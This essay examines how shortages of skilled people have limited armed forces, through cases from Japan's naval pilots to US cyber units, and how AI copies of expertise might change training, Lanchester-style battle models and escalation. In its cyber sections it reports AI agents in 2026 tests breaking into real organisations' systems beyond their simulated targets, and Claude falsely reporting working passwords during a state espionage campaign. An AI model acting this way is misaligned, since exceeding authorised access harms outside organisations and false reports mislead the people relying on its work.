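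### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measured how far AI agents can get in attacking a whole network without help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps. With the same amount of computing, the oldest model completed 1.7 steps on average and the newest 9.8. Ten times as much computing raised the results by up to 59%, and an attacker would need no additional skill to use the extra computing.

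In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

Ten attempts are too few to fix the success rate, which could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 65%. But an attacker who can copy an agent does not need a high rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

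1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

This would be harder on a real network. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the agent and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real target, the first few failures might alert the owners and spoil later attempts. The results therefore show what an agent can do against a weakly defended network. Many networks are weakly defended, though hopefully not the most important military ones.

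The models did much worse on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The newest models in the first study completed an average of fewer than two of the simulation's seven steps. Cutting off a city's power would take this kind of skill, so results from the company network alone are a poor guide to what the models could do in a war. Stronger models have appeared since both sets of tests and would probably do better on each.

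### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that in mid-September it had detected a group using its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

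If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. This is the clearest sign so far that agents can ease a shortage of operators. However, the group succeeded against only a small number of its targets. Claude also sometimes reported having passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

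Anthropic could see how the group used its model, so it is a good source on how the work was divided between people and AI. It is less well placed to know what the group did elsewhere or what the stolen information was worth, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check. The 80 to 90% figure also measures the share of activity without accounting for difficulty. The remaining decisions, such as whether to go ahead against a target, may have needed most of the judgment.

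Montgomery says that by most estimates China has about ten times as many offensive cyber operators as the United States, though this does not make it ten times better. China therefore might not have needed AI to make up for a lack of people. If agents made every operator on both sides five times as productive, China would keep its advantage in numbers. That advantage would shrink only if agents needed so little supervision that the number of operators stopped mattering.

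During tests by AI companies in 2026, agents broke into the systems of real outside organisations. Military supervisors therefore need to limit what an agent can access as well as check its work.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

AI agents could help attackers more than defenders. Attackers already have an advantage because they need only one way in, while a defender has to protect the whole network. Agents let an attacker try many more targets at once, and a failed attempt carries little risk if the victim cannot prove who made it. Some attackers also have a head start. American agencies judged in 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon was trying to place itself inside the networks of essential services so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

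Defenders usually repair weaknesses more slowly than attackers can find them. The Air Force sites left known weaknesses open partly because they lacked staff, so an agent that found more faults would not have helped them much. Some repairs require shutting down or replacing equipment that people depend on, which is also why governments will take years to move to new cryptography.

RAND argued in 2026 that AI should favour defence in the long run. There are good reasons to expect this. A defender has full access to its own code and can use agents to look for faults before anyone else sees the software, while an attacker often has to work from outside. Once a company has repaired a fault, it can send the repair to every customer, so attackers can no longer use that fault against any of them. Agents can also watch a network all night, which would help a force that is short of analysts. If they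 could write, test and install repairs safely, they would remove much of the delay that now favours attackers.

This argument is strongest for new software whose maker still repairs it, and weaker for old industrial equipment and for small organisations that install updates late or never. New code can also bring new faults, so defenders would have to find faults faster than programmers and their agents create them.

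If the Army put the same team of agents on all its networks, any flaw in them would be present in every copy. Sutton has warned of attackers who corrupt the data an AI system learns from. Human analysts also make mistakes, but 133 teams of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Both sides of the argument could be right at different times. Attackers can use a new agent as soon as they have it, while defenders gain the full benefit only after they repair or replace many systems. So for several years, the scarcest people in cyber defence may be those who can install fixes without breaking the network.

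## What the cases share and where they differ

In the seven cases, a shortage of skilled people limited some forces severely and others only slightly. The table below applies the bottleneck test to each force. Skill limited a force "strongly" if it was probably the tightest limit, "partly" if it was one of several tight limits, and "weakly" if something else was clearly scarcer. These ratings are judgements from incomplete records, and several apply only to part of a war.

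| Force | Skill | Lead time | Strongest rival limit | How the force eased the shortage | Did skill limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's naval air service | Flying and repairing aircraft | About a year for a pilot | Carriers in 1942, fuel in 1945 | Shorter courses, then suicide attacks | Strongly, late 1942 to mid-1944 |
| German fighter force | Surviving and winning in the air | Months for a pilot, years to build up schools | Enemy numbers, then fuel | Shorter courses, which raised losses | Strongly, early 1944 |
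| German army, 1933–39 | Leading troops | About two years for a lieutenant | Weapons and ammunition | A cadre, promoted sergeants, recalled veterans | Partly |
| Red Army, 1937–41 | Leading troops and large formations | Up to four years for a lieutenant, far longer for a general | Surprise, missing equipment | Six-month courses, reinstated officers | Strongly, 1941 |
| Wartime codebreakers | Breaking and reading ciphers | Six months for a translator, unpredictable for a great codebreaker | Typists, clerks and machines | Simple tasks, bombes | Partly: strongly for new ciphers, weakly for daily decoding |
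| US Air Force | Leading and planning air operations | Five years for a combat pilot | Aircraft and flying hours | Empty staff posts, bonuses, civilian schools | Weakly at present |
| Ukraine's drone units | Steering a drone into its target | Five weeks to fly, months to fly well | Jamming, faulty drones | Guidance software | Partly |
| US cyber forces | Working inside enemy networks | One to three years | Intelligence, organisation | Bonuses, AI agents in training | Unclear |

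The verdict on the Red Army is the least certain of the strong verdicts. The army's early tank losses suggest that it lacked people who could use tanks well, but a surprise attack would have destroyed many tanks whoever was in command.

### Losses and training time

Shortages did the most damage when a force lost people faster than its schools could replace them. The number of students a force needs depends on its loss rate as well as its lead time:

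students per serving specialist = share lost each month × months of training

A long training time is manageable in peacetime but can be ruinous in a war of attrition. An air force that loses 10% of its pilots a month and takes 12 months to train replacements needs 1.2 students for every pilot at the front just to stay the same size. At 25% a month, the rate at which the Luftwaffe lost fighter pilots in May 1944, it would need three. The US Air Force takes five years to train a combat pilot, but if its pilots stay for an average of 14 years, it needs only about one student for every three pilots.

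Heavy losses alone did not always cause a shortage of skilled people, since the American bomber force in Britain grew despite them. Shortages could also arise without losses. If an army wants to double in size in a year and its officer course lasts a year, it needs one student for every serving officer. This helps to explain why the German and Soviet armies ran short of officers in peacetime.

In the Luftwaffe, the US Air Force and US Cyber Command, highly skilled people were scarcer than people with the basic qualification. Training more students helps such a force only after several years, and only if enough of them stay.

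### How forces eased their shortages

A cadre worked well for the German army because it had years to train before the army grew. But a cadre works only if the force protects it, and the Luftwaffe failed to protect its instructors, as Stalin did his senior officers.

Nearly every force lowered its standards at some point, with very different results. Cuts to training seem to have done little harm in Britain's Japanese-language course or the US Navy's carrier program, but they did great harm in the Japanese and German flying schools. Whether a short course is a good idea depends on whether people still need what it leaves out.

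Dividing expert work into simple tasks suited codebreaking because a message could pass from one desk to the next. A fighter pilot's job is much harder to divide because the pilot has to see, decide and steer within seconds. Drone crews fall in between, since a navigator can give directions while the pilot flies.

Machines took over tasks that engineers could define narrowly, such as testing Enigma settings, correcting a carrier approach or following a truck in a video. The machines also created work for other people, such as bombe operators and drone technicians.

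Supporting staff were sometimes scarcer than the famous experts, as typists were at Bletchley and mechanics were in the Japanese navy. The typist shortage was much easier to fix, because Britain could move typists from other offices within weeks, while Japan could not find thousands of aircraft mechanics that way.

### The longbow and the musket

England's change from the longbow to firearms in the 16th century is a much older example of a machine that supposedly replaced skill. In the usual account, an archer needed years of practice, while almost anyone could soon learn to fire a musket. There is some truth in this, since many war bows took about 150 pounds of force to draw, and boys trained with heavier and heavier bows as they grew.

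Bow vs. Musket's *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (2017), an enthusiast's essay that quotes many writers of the time, disputes the usual account and traces it to the historian Michael Roberts in the 1950s. English soldiers argued in print about the range, accuracy and power of the two weapons, but Bow vs. Musket found none who gave quick or cheap training as an advantage of firearms. A musketeer handled gunpowder while holding a burning cord, so a badly trained one could blow up men on his own side. He also had to keep his place in a complicated formation.

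Training musketeers was also expensive. In 1567 the English government considered, then abandoned, a plan to train 4,000 men with firearms for £16,656 a year. That was about £4 a man, or 125 days' pay for an ordinary person. Archery cost the government almost nothing, because the law made men practise in their own time and fined those who did not.

According to the essay, muskets are easier to aim than bows and require less strength, so a complete beginner probably became useful sooner with a musket, though at greater cost to the government. England chose to spend its training money on firearms while it could still call on large numbers of men who had practised archery, although it had fewer very good archers by the middle of the century. The main reason was probably the musket's power rather than a shortage of archers, since a bullet at close range could pierce armour that stopped most arrows.

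Politics may explain why other countries had so few longbowmen. In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, Allen and Leeson (2015) consider the crossbow inferior to the longbow and ask why France and Scotland kept it. The longbow was cheap and easy to make, but a ruler who adopted it had to train large numbers of people to use it, and a rebellious noble could then turn them against him. Allen and Leeson argue that only England was stable enough to take the risk, which would mean the French and Scottish kings could have trained archers but were afraid to.

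The theory concerns the choice between longbow and crossbow, so it does little to explain the later move to firearms. English history also fits the theory imperfectly. Hodgkins argues in *'Arrayed as if for War'* that English rebels between 1381 and 1554 could be tough opponents, with effective weapons, training and leadership. This makes a king's fear of trained archers more believable but also shows that England had plenty of rebellions of its own.

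### Which shortages people study

The seven cases are not a fair sample of armed forces. Japan's naval pilots are famous because Japan ran out of good ones. Historians have less to explain when an air force trained enough pilots in time. Armed forces today also have a reason to publicise their shortages, since it helps them ask for money.

Suppose 20 of 100 forces ran badly short of skill and the other 80 coped. If historians wrote about 80% of the forces that ran short and 10% of those that coped, they would describe 16 of the first group and 8 of the second. Two-thirds of the histories would then describe a shortage, although only a fifth of the forces had one.

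This bias makes it hard to tell how common such shortages are, but it doesn't undermine the evidence about any one force. The Luftwaffe's losses were just as damaging whether or not other air forces coped. A fairer comparison would cover every force that grew quickly or suffered heavy losses, including those that coped, such as Britain's Bomber Command, and identify which ones ran short of skilled people.

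### Schooling and results in battle

Statistical studies partly avoid this problem because they include many battles that are not known for a shortage of skill. Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004) examined why democracies seemed to fight better than other states. It started with 381 battles fought since 1900, taken from a list compiled for the US Army, and analysed the 223 for which there was enough information.

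The study measured results by dividing the attacker's casualties by the defender's, so lower numbers favor the attacker. It used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The measure of human capital was each country's average years of primary and secondary schooling before the war. The study used recent coups as a sign of bad relations between governments and armies, and the most common religion as a rough stand-in for culture.

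| Factors included | Democratic attackers | Better-schooled attackers | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, troop numbers, weapons | Did better | Not tested | 4% |
| The same, plus schooling, coups and culture | Did worse | Did better | 42% |
| The same, without culture | No clear difference | No clear difference | 8% |

Democracies seemed to fight better mainly because they tended to have more schooling, fewer coups and Western cultures. In the fullest version of Biddle and Long's model, raising the attacker's share of the two sides' schooling from 50% to 60% would cut the attacker's losses per defender lost by about 11%, assuming they used natural logarithms, as most such studies do. Having more troops made no clear difference in any version.

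The result for schooling is fragile, however, because it disappears when the culture measures are left out. Two of these measures have particularly strong effects but cover very few countries. One compares the United States with Japan and North Korea, and the other compares Israel with its Arab opponents. Biddle and Long warn that something other than culture may set these countries apart.

The list of battles also contains mistakes. In 1984 reviewers checked 159 entries in an early version and found two-thirds of them wrong. The Army then corrected it twice. When Biddle and Long checked 33 entries in the later version, six were still off by at least 20%. They argue that random errors are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. That is a fair defence of the overall approach, but when one factor is badly measured, the analysis can attribute its effect to a related factor.

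### Schooling, wealth and organisation

Wealth is one such factor. In 2010 the political scientist Michael Beckley repeated the analysis with income per head added. Richer countries did better, and schooling and the two strong culture measures no longer had a clear effect. Recent coups still went with worse results, as did democracy.

The link between wealth and results was fairly robust. It remained when Beckley removed the most unequal pairs of opponents, when he counted only one battle a month between the same two sides, and when he measured wealth by energy use or steel production. It also appeared in a separate list of wars. Military spending per soldier had no clear effect once he included the other factors.

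Skill may still matter, because Beckley argues that wealth helps armies partly by making them more skilled. For example, the engines of one Soviet tank model reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its tanks in storage and brought them out for exercises only once or twice a year. A richer country with more reliable engines would have had both better tanks and better-trained crews, and a regression cannot easily separate the two effects.

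Education and organisation are also correlated with wealth. Rich countries can afford more schools, and educated workers help make a country rich. Rich countries also have fewer coups, so their leaders have less reason to purge able officers or forbid them to talk to one another. Biddle and Long's data record how many tanks and guns each side had but not how good they were, so an advantage that seems to come from schooling may come from better equipment.

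Years of schooling are also a poor measure of military skill. Biddle and Long used figures from before each war, so their measure could not reflect changes during the war. The average Japanese adult had about as much schooling in 1944 as in 1941, but the average naval pilot had far less flying experience. Their study therefore cannot detect the pattern that did the most harm to Japan and Germany, which was losing skilled people faster than they could train replacements.

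Casualty ratios also leave out much of what wins wars. They measure how well each side fights for its size, so they are a poor test of whether size matters. Beckley quotes a Finnish saying that one Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but a large enough Russian army could still win. The Red Army won its war even though it lost millions of people while its officers learned their jobs.

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* draws on a newer and broader set of wars. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), it covers conventional wars with at least 500 battle deaths, including some colonial and civil wars. Lawfare reports that Lyall tests several common explanations of how well armies fight, including the idea that volunteers do better than conscripts because they are more skilled and motivated. He finds these insufficient and points to inequality between ethnic groups. According to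 a summary by ISSF, which published a scholars' discussion of the book, soldiers from groups that the state has mistreated are less willing to fight for it and more likely to desert. An army could therefore have plenty of trained people and still fight badly, for reasons that could not be seen in figures on schooling and income.

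## Raising forces when expertise can be copied

An armed force that could copy skilled performance would no longer have to train another person for each aircraft it wanted to fly. When it lost a machine, it would keep what it had learned. But it would still need factories, fuel, mechanics, information about the enemy and people with the authority to order an attack. All its copies would share the same faults, and beginners might lose the work that now turns them into experts.

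### Training, losses and lessons

Additional copies of a skilled AI would take almost no time to produce, but the first would still take time to develop. Software beat an F-16 pilot in DARPA's simulated dogfights in 2020, yet six years later the US Air Force was still testing software for its uncrewed jets. The Air Force can train a human combat pilot in five years. Once a program can do the job, however, the Air Force would not have to repeat the development work for each additional aircraft.

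At the Luftwaffe's loss rate in May 1944, replacing lost pilots would have required three students in training for every pilot at the front, assuming training took a year. If pilots could be copied, no students would be needed, however high the losses. The instructors, aircraft and fuel used for training could all go to the front.

Copying would also change how much experience a force has. If a force of 500 pilots loses and replaces 10% of them every month, the average pilot has served for about ten months and, at ten flights a month, has made about 100 flights. At the same rate, 500 copies of a program would make 50,000 flights in ten months, and developers could use the records of all of them to train the next version, which every replacement would run from the start.

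This works only if the records come back. When the enemy shoots down an aircraft, the most useful record may be lost, especially if jamming has cut the aircraft's radio link. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, proposes connecting every military platform to satellites that could send a flight's data to the United States in seconds. He compares this with how engineers gave the P-51 fighter a better engine after pilots reported that it performed poorly at altitude.

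Developers must then find out what went wrong, retrain the software, test it and send it out. Suppose this takes three weeks and the enemy introduces a new decoy every four weeks. The software would be up to date for only one week in four, however fast the force could copy it.

### What still takes time

Lavelle expects laboratories, factories, test ranges and combat data to become the scarce inputs once intelligence is plentiful. An AI system could design a missile overnight, but somebody would still have to find the raw materials, change the assembly line and fire the missile to see whether it worked.

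The supply of parts may be an even more basic problem. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), building very large numbers of autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. It expects a war with China to remove much of the bureaucratic resistance to military AI but not all the industrial obstacles, and warns that starting after the war begins might be too late. Britain and its dominions had to agree on their flying schools more than three years before the schools' output peaked. A country that relies on AI that copies pilots' skills may need to build its drone factories just as early.

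Software also has to be tested differently from a pilot. An instructor who has watched a student fly can usually guess how the student will handle a somewhat different situation, but software that does well on one set of images may fail on slightly different ones. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, warns that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit also cannot easily judge whether using it is lawful. Copying a targeting analyst a thousand times would produce many more proposed targets without adding people authorized to approve them.

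Some of the remaining work is organisational. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Pentagon will get the full benefit of drones only if it changes its doctrine, training, personnel and facilities together. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* includes among the signs of organisational change proposals in Congress for teams to manage, oversee and assess the military's AI models, and those teams will need skilled people too.

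### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and five RAND colleagues, January 2026) examines how war might change if human intelligence were no longer a constraint. It covers four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in computer networks. The researchers advise the US military to use AI in ways that favour large numbers, deception, local initiative and resilient networks.

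Deception is one skill that has been scarce. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team points out that famous successes, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs. Software could plan such tricks continuously, sending out decoys and false radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite was overhead.

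Better software would not necessarily help the other side see through this, and RAND gives two reasons. The first is that combining reports from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This is a weak obstacle, because approximate methods often work well in practice. The second reason is stronger, which is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

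A lack of information is also why RAND does not expect one brilliant AI general to run everything from headquarters. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, so RAND expects armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them.

### The Lanchester square law

RAND's case for quantity uses a model of battle that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1914. Suppose a red force has *R* aircraft and each destroys *r* enemy aircraft an hour. A green force has *G* aircraft and each destroys *g* an hour. Then:

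red losses per hour = *g* × *G*

green losses per hour = *r* × *R*

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates. The result is that *rR*² − *gG*² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, red can never be the side that reaches zero, so red wins. Each side's strength is therefore

strength = lethality of each aircraft × number of aircraft²

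A larger force has more aircraft shooting, and the enemy must shoot down more aircraft to defeat it. Its strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, so a force three times as large can match one whose aircraft are each nine times as lethal. RAND illustrates this with the Me 262, the German jet fighter of 1944–45, which it credits with a nine-to-one advantage over the propeller-driven P-51. On these figures, three P-51s for every jet would have offset that advantage.

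In RAND's modern example, 300 very advanced aircraft fight 950 cheaper ones, and each advanced aircraft is nine times as lethal. The two forces' strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500, so the cheaper force wins, with about 304 of its 950 aircraft left.

*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that under Lanchester's square law, a small increase in numbers can make up for a lack of expertise. A force whose pilots are 20% less effective than the enemy's needs only about 12% more aircraft to match the enemy's strength.

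### Why copied pilots favour numbers

A large force of cheap aircraft has always needed many pilots, so it has cost more than the price of the aircraft suggests. The table applies US Air Force figures to RAND's example, with one pilot for each crewed aircraft, RAND's lowest estimate of training costs ($5.6 million) and nine practice flights a month. It assumes that the two sides fight until one is destroyed and that the pilot of every lost aircraft is lost too.

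| | 300 advanced aircraft with pilots | 950 cheaper aircraft with pilots | 950 cheaper aircraft with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training pilots | $1.7 billion | $5.3 billion | None, but the software costs money to develop |
| Practice flights a month | 2,700 | 8,550 | Few |
| Pilots lost | 300 | 646 | None |

With human pilots, the larger force wins the battle but loses more than twice as many pilots as the smaller force, and each replacement takes five years. It might then be too weak to fight the next battle. If software flies the aircraft, the larger force has to replace only the aircraft.

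Uncrewed aircraft are also cheaper to build because they need no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. A force can store them for years, as it does missiles. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the J-20 were nine times as lethal, a force could match it with three robotic aircraft for each J-20 and spend less than two-thirds as much on aircraft.

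Under the square law, an aircraft 4.7 times as expensive is worth buying only if it is more than about 22 (4.7²) times as lethal. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the best any side can do against a capable opponent. That may be too low. In an earlier RAND model of an air war over Taiwan, described in The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, the F-22 had an advantage of 27 to one over Chinese aircraft, although the American and Taiwanese aircraft together averaged less than five to one.

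### What the law leaves out

The square law assumes that every aircraft can reach the battle and fire at any enemy. If the 300 advanced aircraft could fight the other force in two successive groups of 475, then by the same equations they would destroy all 950 and keep about 200 of their own. Speed, range and good planning could therefore reverse the result, though none of them appears in the formula.

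Real air battles have not followed the law closely. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) compared daily flights and losses in 1940 and found that the ratio of the two sides' losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of their numbers. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price) added data from the Pacific, Korea and Vietnam and found no tactical advantage in massing aircraft, and sometimes a disadvantage. An outnumbered defender can do well by hiding part of its force and attacking an enemy that presents many targets. Land battles have not fitted the law much better. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990), a study for the US Army, concluded that the law had mostly failed when analysts compared it with historical data.

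The outcome of RAND's example depends on which law is used. Lanchester also described a linear law, for hand-to-hand fighting or unaimed fire, in which strength is lethality multiplied by number. Under that law, the 300 advanced aircraft have a strength of 2,700 against 950 for the other side, and win easily. To match them, the other side would need 2,700 aircraft and would spend nearly twice as much, even at RAND's low price for robotic fighters.

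Dependence on mechanics can move a force from the square law towards the linear one. In one of MacKay's versions, each fighting unit's effectiveness depends on how many support units it has. If a force doubles its aircraft but not its repair crews, each aircraft gets half the support. The force's strength then only doubles, instead of quadrupling as it would under the square law.

Adding aircraft also helps little if each one falls below some minimum quality. In the simulated swarm fights in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), defenders whose weapons had too short a range faced an attacking force that was in effect 10 to 100 times larger. The slow German twin-engined fighters of 1944 had a similar problem, and adding more of them would mostly have increased losses.

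A better case for quantity rests on long campaigns. In the first half of 1944 the Luftwaffe destroyed 2,216 Allied aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010 of its own, according to Horwood and colleagues, so the exchanges were roughly even. It still lost control of the air, partly because the Americans could replace their losses and Germany could not. A long campaign favours the side that replaces its losses faster, whether or not the square law holds. Copying pilots would remove one of the slowest parts of replacing losses. A force would then be limited by how fast it could replace aircraft, which is the limit RAND's cheaper designs are meant to ease.

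### Cheap prediction and human judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay think AI will make people more important in war. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. Judgment means deciding which goals are worth pursuing and which harms are unacceptable.

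Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that data and judgment are complements to prediction, so more prediction increases the need for both, just as people want more butter when bread becomes cheaper and they buy more of it. An army that can identify ten times as many possible targets has to make many more decisions about which to attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the value of AI to vary with the task.

| Data | Goals | Example | Likely result |
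|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Clear | Supply and administration | Machines can take over |
| Plentiful | Hard to settle | Intelligence and planning | People and machines work together |
| Sparse | Clear | Choosing targets | Machines may attack the wrong things |
| Sparse | Hard to settle | Strategy and command | People do better |

An enemy will also try to shift the problem toward tasks that machines do badly. It can feed them false data or change its tactics so that old data no longer applies. It can also attack judgment, by spreading disinformation or dividing allies over what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, therefore expect wars with AI to involve a lot of uncertainty and controversy. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, similarly concludes that in intelligence work the necessary data is often missing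 or false, and that AI cannot be relied on for judgment.

### Agents that do more than predict

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about systems that mostly classified things and forecast outcomes. An AI agent in 2026 can also act. When it attacks a simulated network, it chooses which computer to try, runs the tools, reads the results and changes its plan if they are poor. It makes many small judgments as it collects data, predicts and acts.

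This weakens one step in their argument, the assumption that each prediction outside a few well-defined tasks needs a person to judge what to do with it. Judgment can become more valuable even as fewer jobs require it. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, people made only a few important decisions. Each was probably more valuable than before because so much activity depended on it, but the group may have needed fewer people to make them.

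The argument has held up better on whether AI can recognise limits. During tests in 2026, AI companies' agents broke into real organisations' systems, although they were supposed to attack only simulated ones. They pursued the goal well but were bad at recognising where they should stop, which an armed force must do to follow its rules of engagement.

Armed forces have begun using AI before there is a clear answer. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that the US military used Claude in Operation Absolute Resolve and in the Iran war, through a system called Maven. ARI worries mainly that general-purpose models are being used for many more kinds of military work than older autonomous weapons were, which would include tasks with poor data and disputed goals.

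People may also keep the authority to judge but lack the time to do it. CNAS (2026) expects that as machines take over analysis and the choice of targets, people will be unable to supervise everything the machines do. A less obvious form of this problem arises in planning, where an AI system can draft a neat campaign plan without settling which goal comes first. A recent article in War on the Rocks recommends using AI to expose such choices between goals rather than to produce finished plans.

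In comments published by Georgia Tech, Lindsay has asked when judgment will be automated and whether parts of it cannot be. Agents can already make many of the small decisions inside a task, especially when they can check the result, as they could with HAWK. There is much less evidence that they can decide what a war is for or how much risk to accept, and people may want to keep those decisions even if software becomes good at them.

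### The same fault in every copy

Suppose an enemy decoy has a 5% chance of fooling any one pilot, and 100 pilots each meet it separately. About five will be fooled, and hardly ever more than a dozen. Now suppose 100 drones run identical software, which the decoy has a 5% chance of fooling. Usually it fools none of the drones, but one time in 20 it fools all 100. The average loss is the same, but an air force can survive losing five aircraft much more easily than losing its whole fleet at once.

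The enemy can also improve those odds by trying one decoy after another until one works, then using it everywhere. It may capture a drone and study its software, as Russia can in Ukraine.

Some evidence suggests that this danger is smaller than academic research implies. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that many attacks using patterns designed to hide objects from AI are impractical in war because the attacker needs to know too much about the system. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further, according to RAND. But the researchers also found that ordinary methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective. A camouflage net that hides something from one copy will still hide it from all of them, and an enemy who has captured a drone already knows a good deal about the system.

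Human forces also have shared faults, since doctrine teaches everyone the same mistakes, but people can disagree with doctrine. In the Battle of Britain, Keith Park sent up one or two squadrons at a time, while Trafford Leigh-Mallory wanted to gather fighters into "Big Wings" before attacking. Horwood and colleagues think Park was right. If copies of Leigh-Mallory had held every command, nobody would have tried Park's approach.

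An armed force could protect itself by using two or three independently developed systems, but developing each one would be expensive, and systems trained on the same images might still share some faults. Developers can repair a fault in every copy at once, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of people if enough of the force survives the first attack.

### Where future supervisors would come from

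People learn judgment partly by doing simpler work. A junior analyst who spends years identifying vehicles in photographs also learns to tell when a photograph is misleading. If software identifies the vehicles instead, the army may work faster now but have one fewer senior analyst in ten years.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) built an economic model of this problem. In the model, people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Novices accept lower pay for routine work because it lets them learn tacit skills from the experts they meet. Machines can also do this work, and when they become cheap, experts use them and take on fewer novices. Production rises at first, but fewer people learn the skills. With enough automation, tacit knowledge gradually disappears and growth stops.

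In the model, firms automate too much because novices have no money to pay experts for the chance to learn. Ide estimates that automating 5% of entry-level work would lower annual growth in American output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and that automating 30% would lower it by 0.35. In the second case, slower growth would cancel out a one-time gain of 7% from AI within 20 years. These figures are rough illustrations rather than forecasts, and they leave out any new ideas that AI might contribute.

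Unlike the firms in this model, armed forces train most of their own specialists and can order an experienced officer to teach, so they could keep some beginners' jobs even when software does them more cheaply. But they would have to protect those jobs during a crisis or a budget cut, and the Luftwaffe failed to protect its flying schools under similar pressure.

The damage would be slow to appear. Suppose a force has 100 supervisors, loses 10% of them each year and takes in 100 beginners a year, of whom 10 eventually become supervisors. Software then does 70% of the beginners' work, so the force takes in only 30 a year and eventually gets three new supervisors from each group. The number of supervisors holds steady at first, because beginners from the earlier, larger groups are still being promoted. Once the smaller groups start to become supervisors, the number falls to 71 after five years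 and 54 after ten. Meanwhile, the force may have many more agents to supervise, including teams like those the Army's Task Force Lexington is building.

AI can also help people learn. Ide finds that systems that advise people could make up for part of the lost experience, though they may also give beginners less reason to practise. An armed force could let trainees do the work before showing them the software's answer, or have them investigate cases where the software failed. That would take time, which a force short of people would be tempted to save. The shortage would matter less if software could reliably supervise other software, but until then somebody who has learned the job has to check it.

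## Escalation when expert forces can grow quickly

A state that could add thousands of skilled operators within weeks might alarm its rivals before it used any of them. A rival that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to fight this year, even if neither side wants a war. Training specialists has usually been slow and fairly visible, which has given rivals time to respond. AI copies of experts could be added faster and with less warning. They would also let armed forces lose machines instead of people, which may make some crises easier to contain.

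### The commitment problem

War destroys things that two states could have divided between them, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to settle. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to use its strength later, but no court or police force can enforce that promise. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

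Better information would not always prevent such a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims. He finds that large, rapid shifts in power can also explain surprise attacks, as well as wars over territory that would strengthen whoever holds it, such as the Golan Heights.

### A two-period example

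Suppose two states divide a prize, such as the income from a disputed territory, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*, and its chance will grow by Δ before the second period. A war today settles both periods, because the winner takes the whole prize each time. War costs the rival *c*, and the rival gives the second period a weight of *d* compared with the first. If it fights now, it can expect

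(1 − *p*)(1 + *d*) − *c*

If the rival waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize today. In the second period, the rising state will concede only what the rival could get by fighting then, which is 1 − *p* − Δ − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*(1 − *p* − Δ − *c*)

The rival fights now if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

*d*Δ > *p* + (1 − *d*)*c*

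In one example, a rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today, its rival gives the future a weight of 0.9, and war would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.1.

| Shift in power (Δ) | Value of fighting now | Most the rival can get by waiting | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.45 | Wait |
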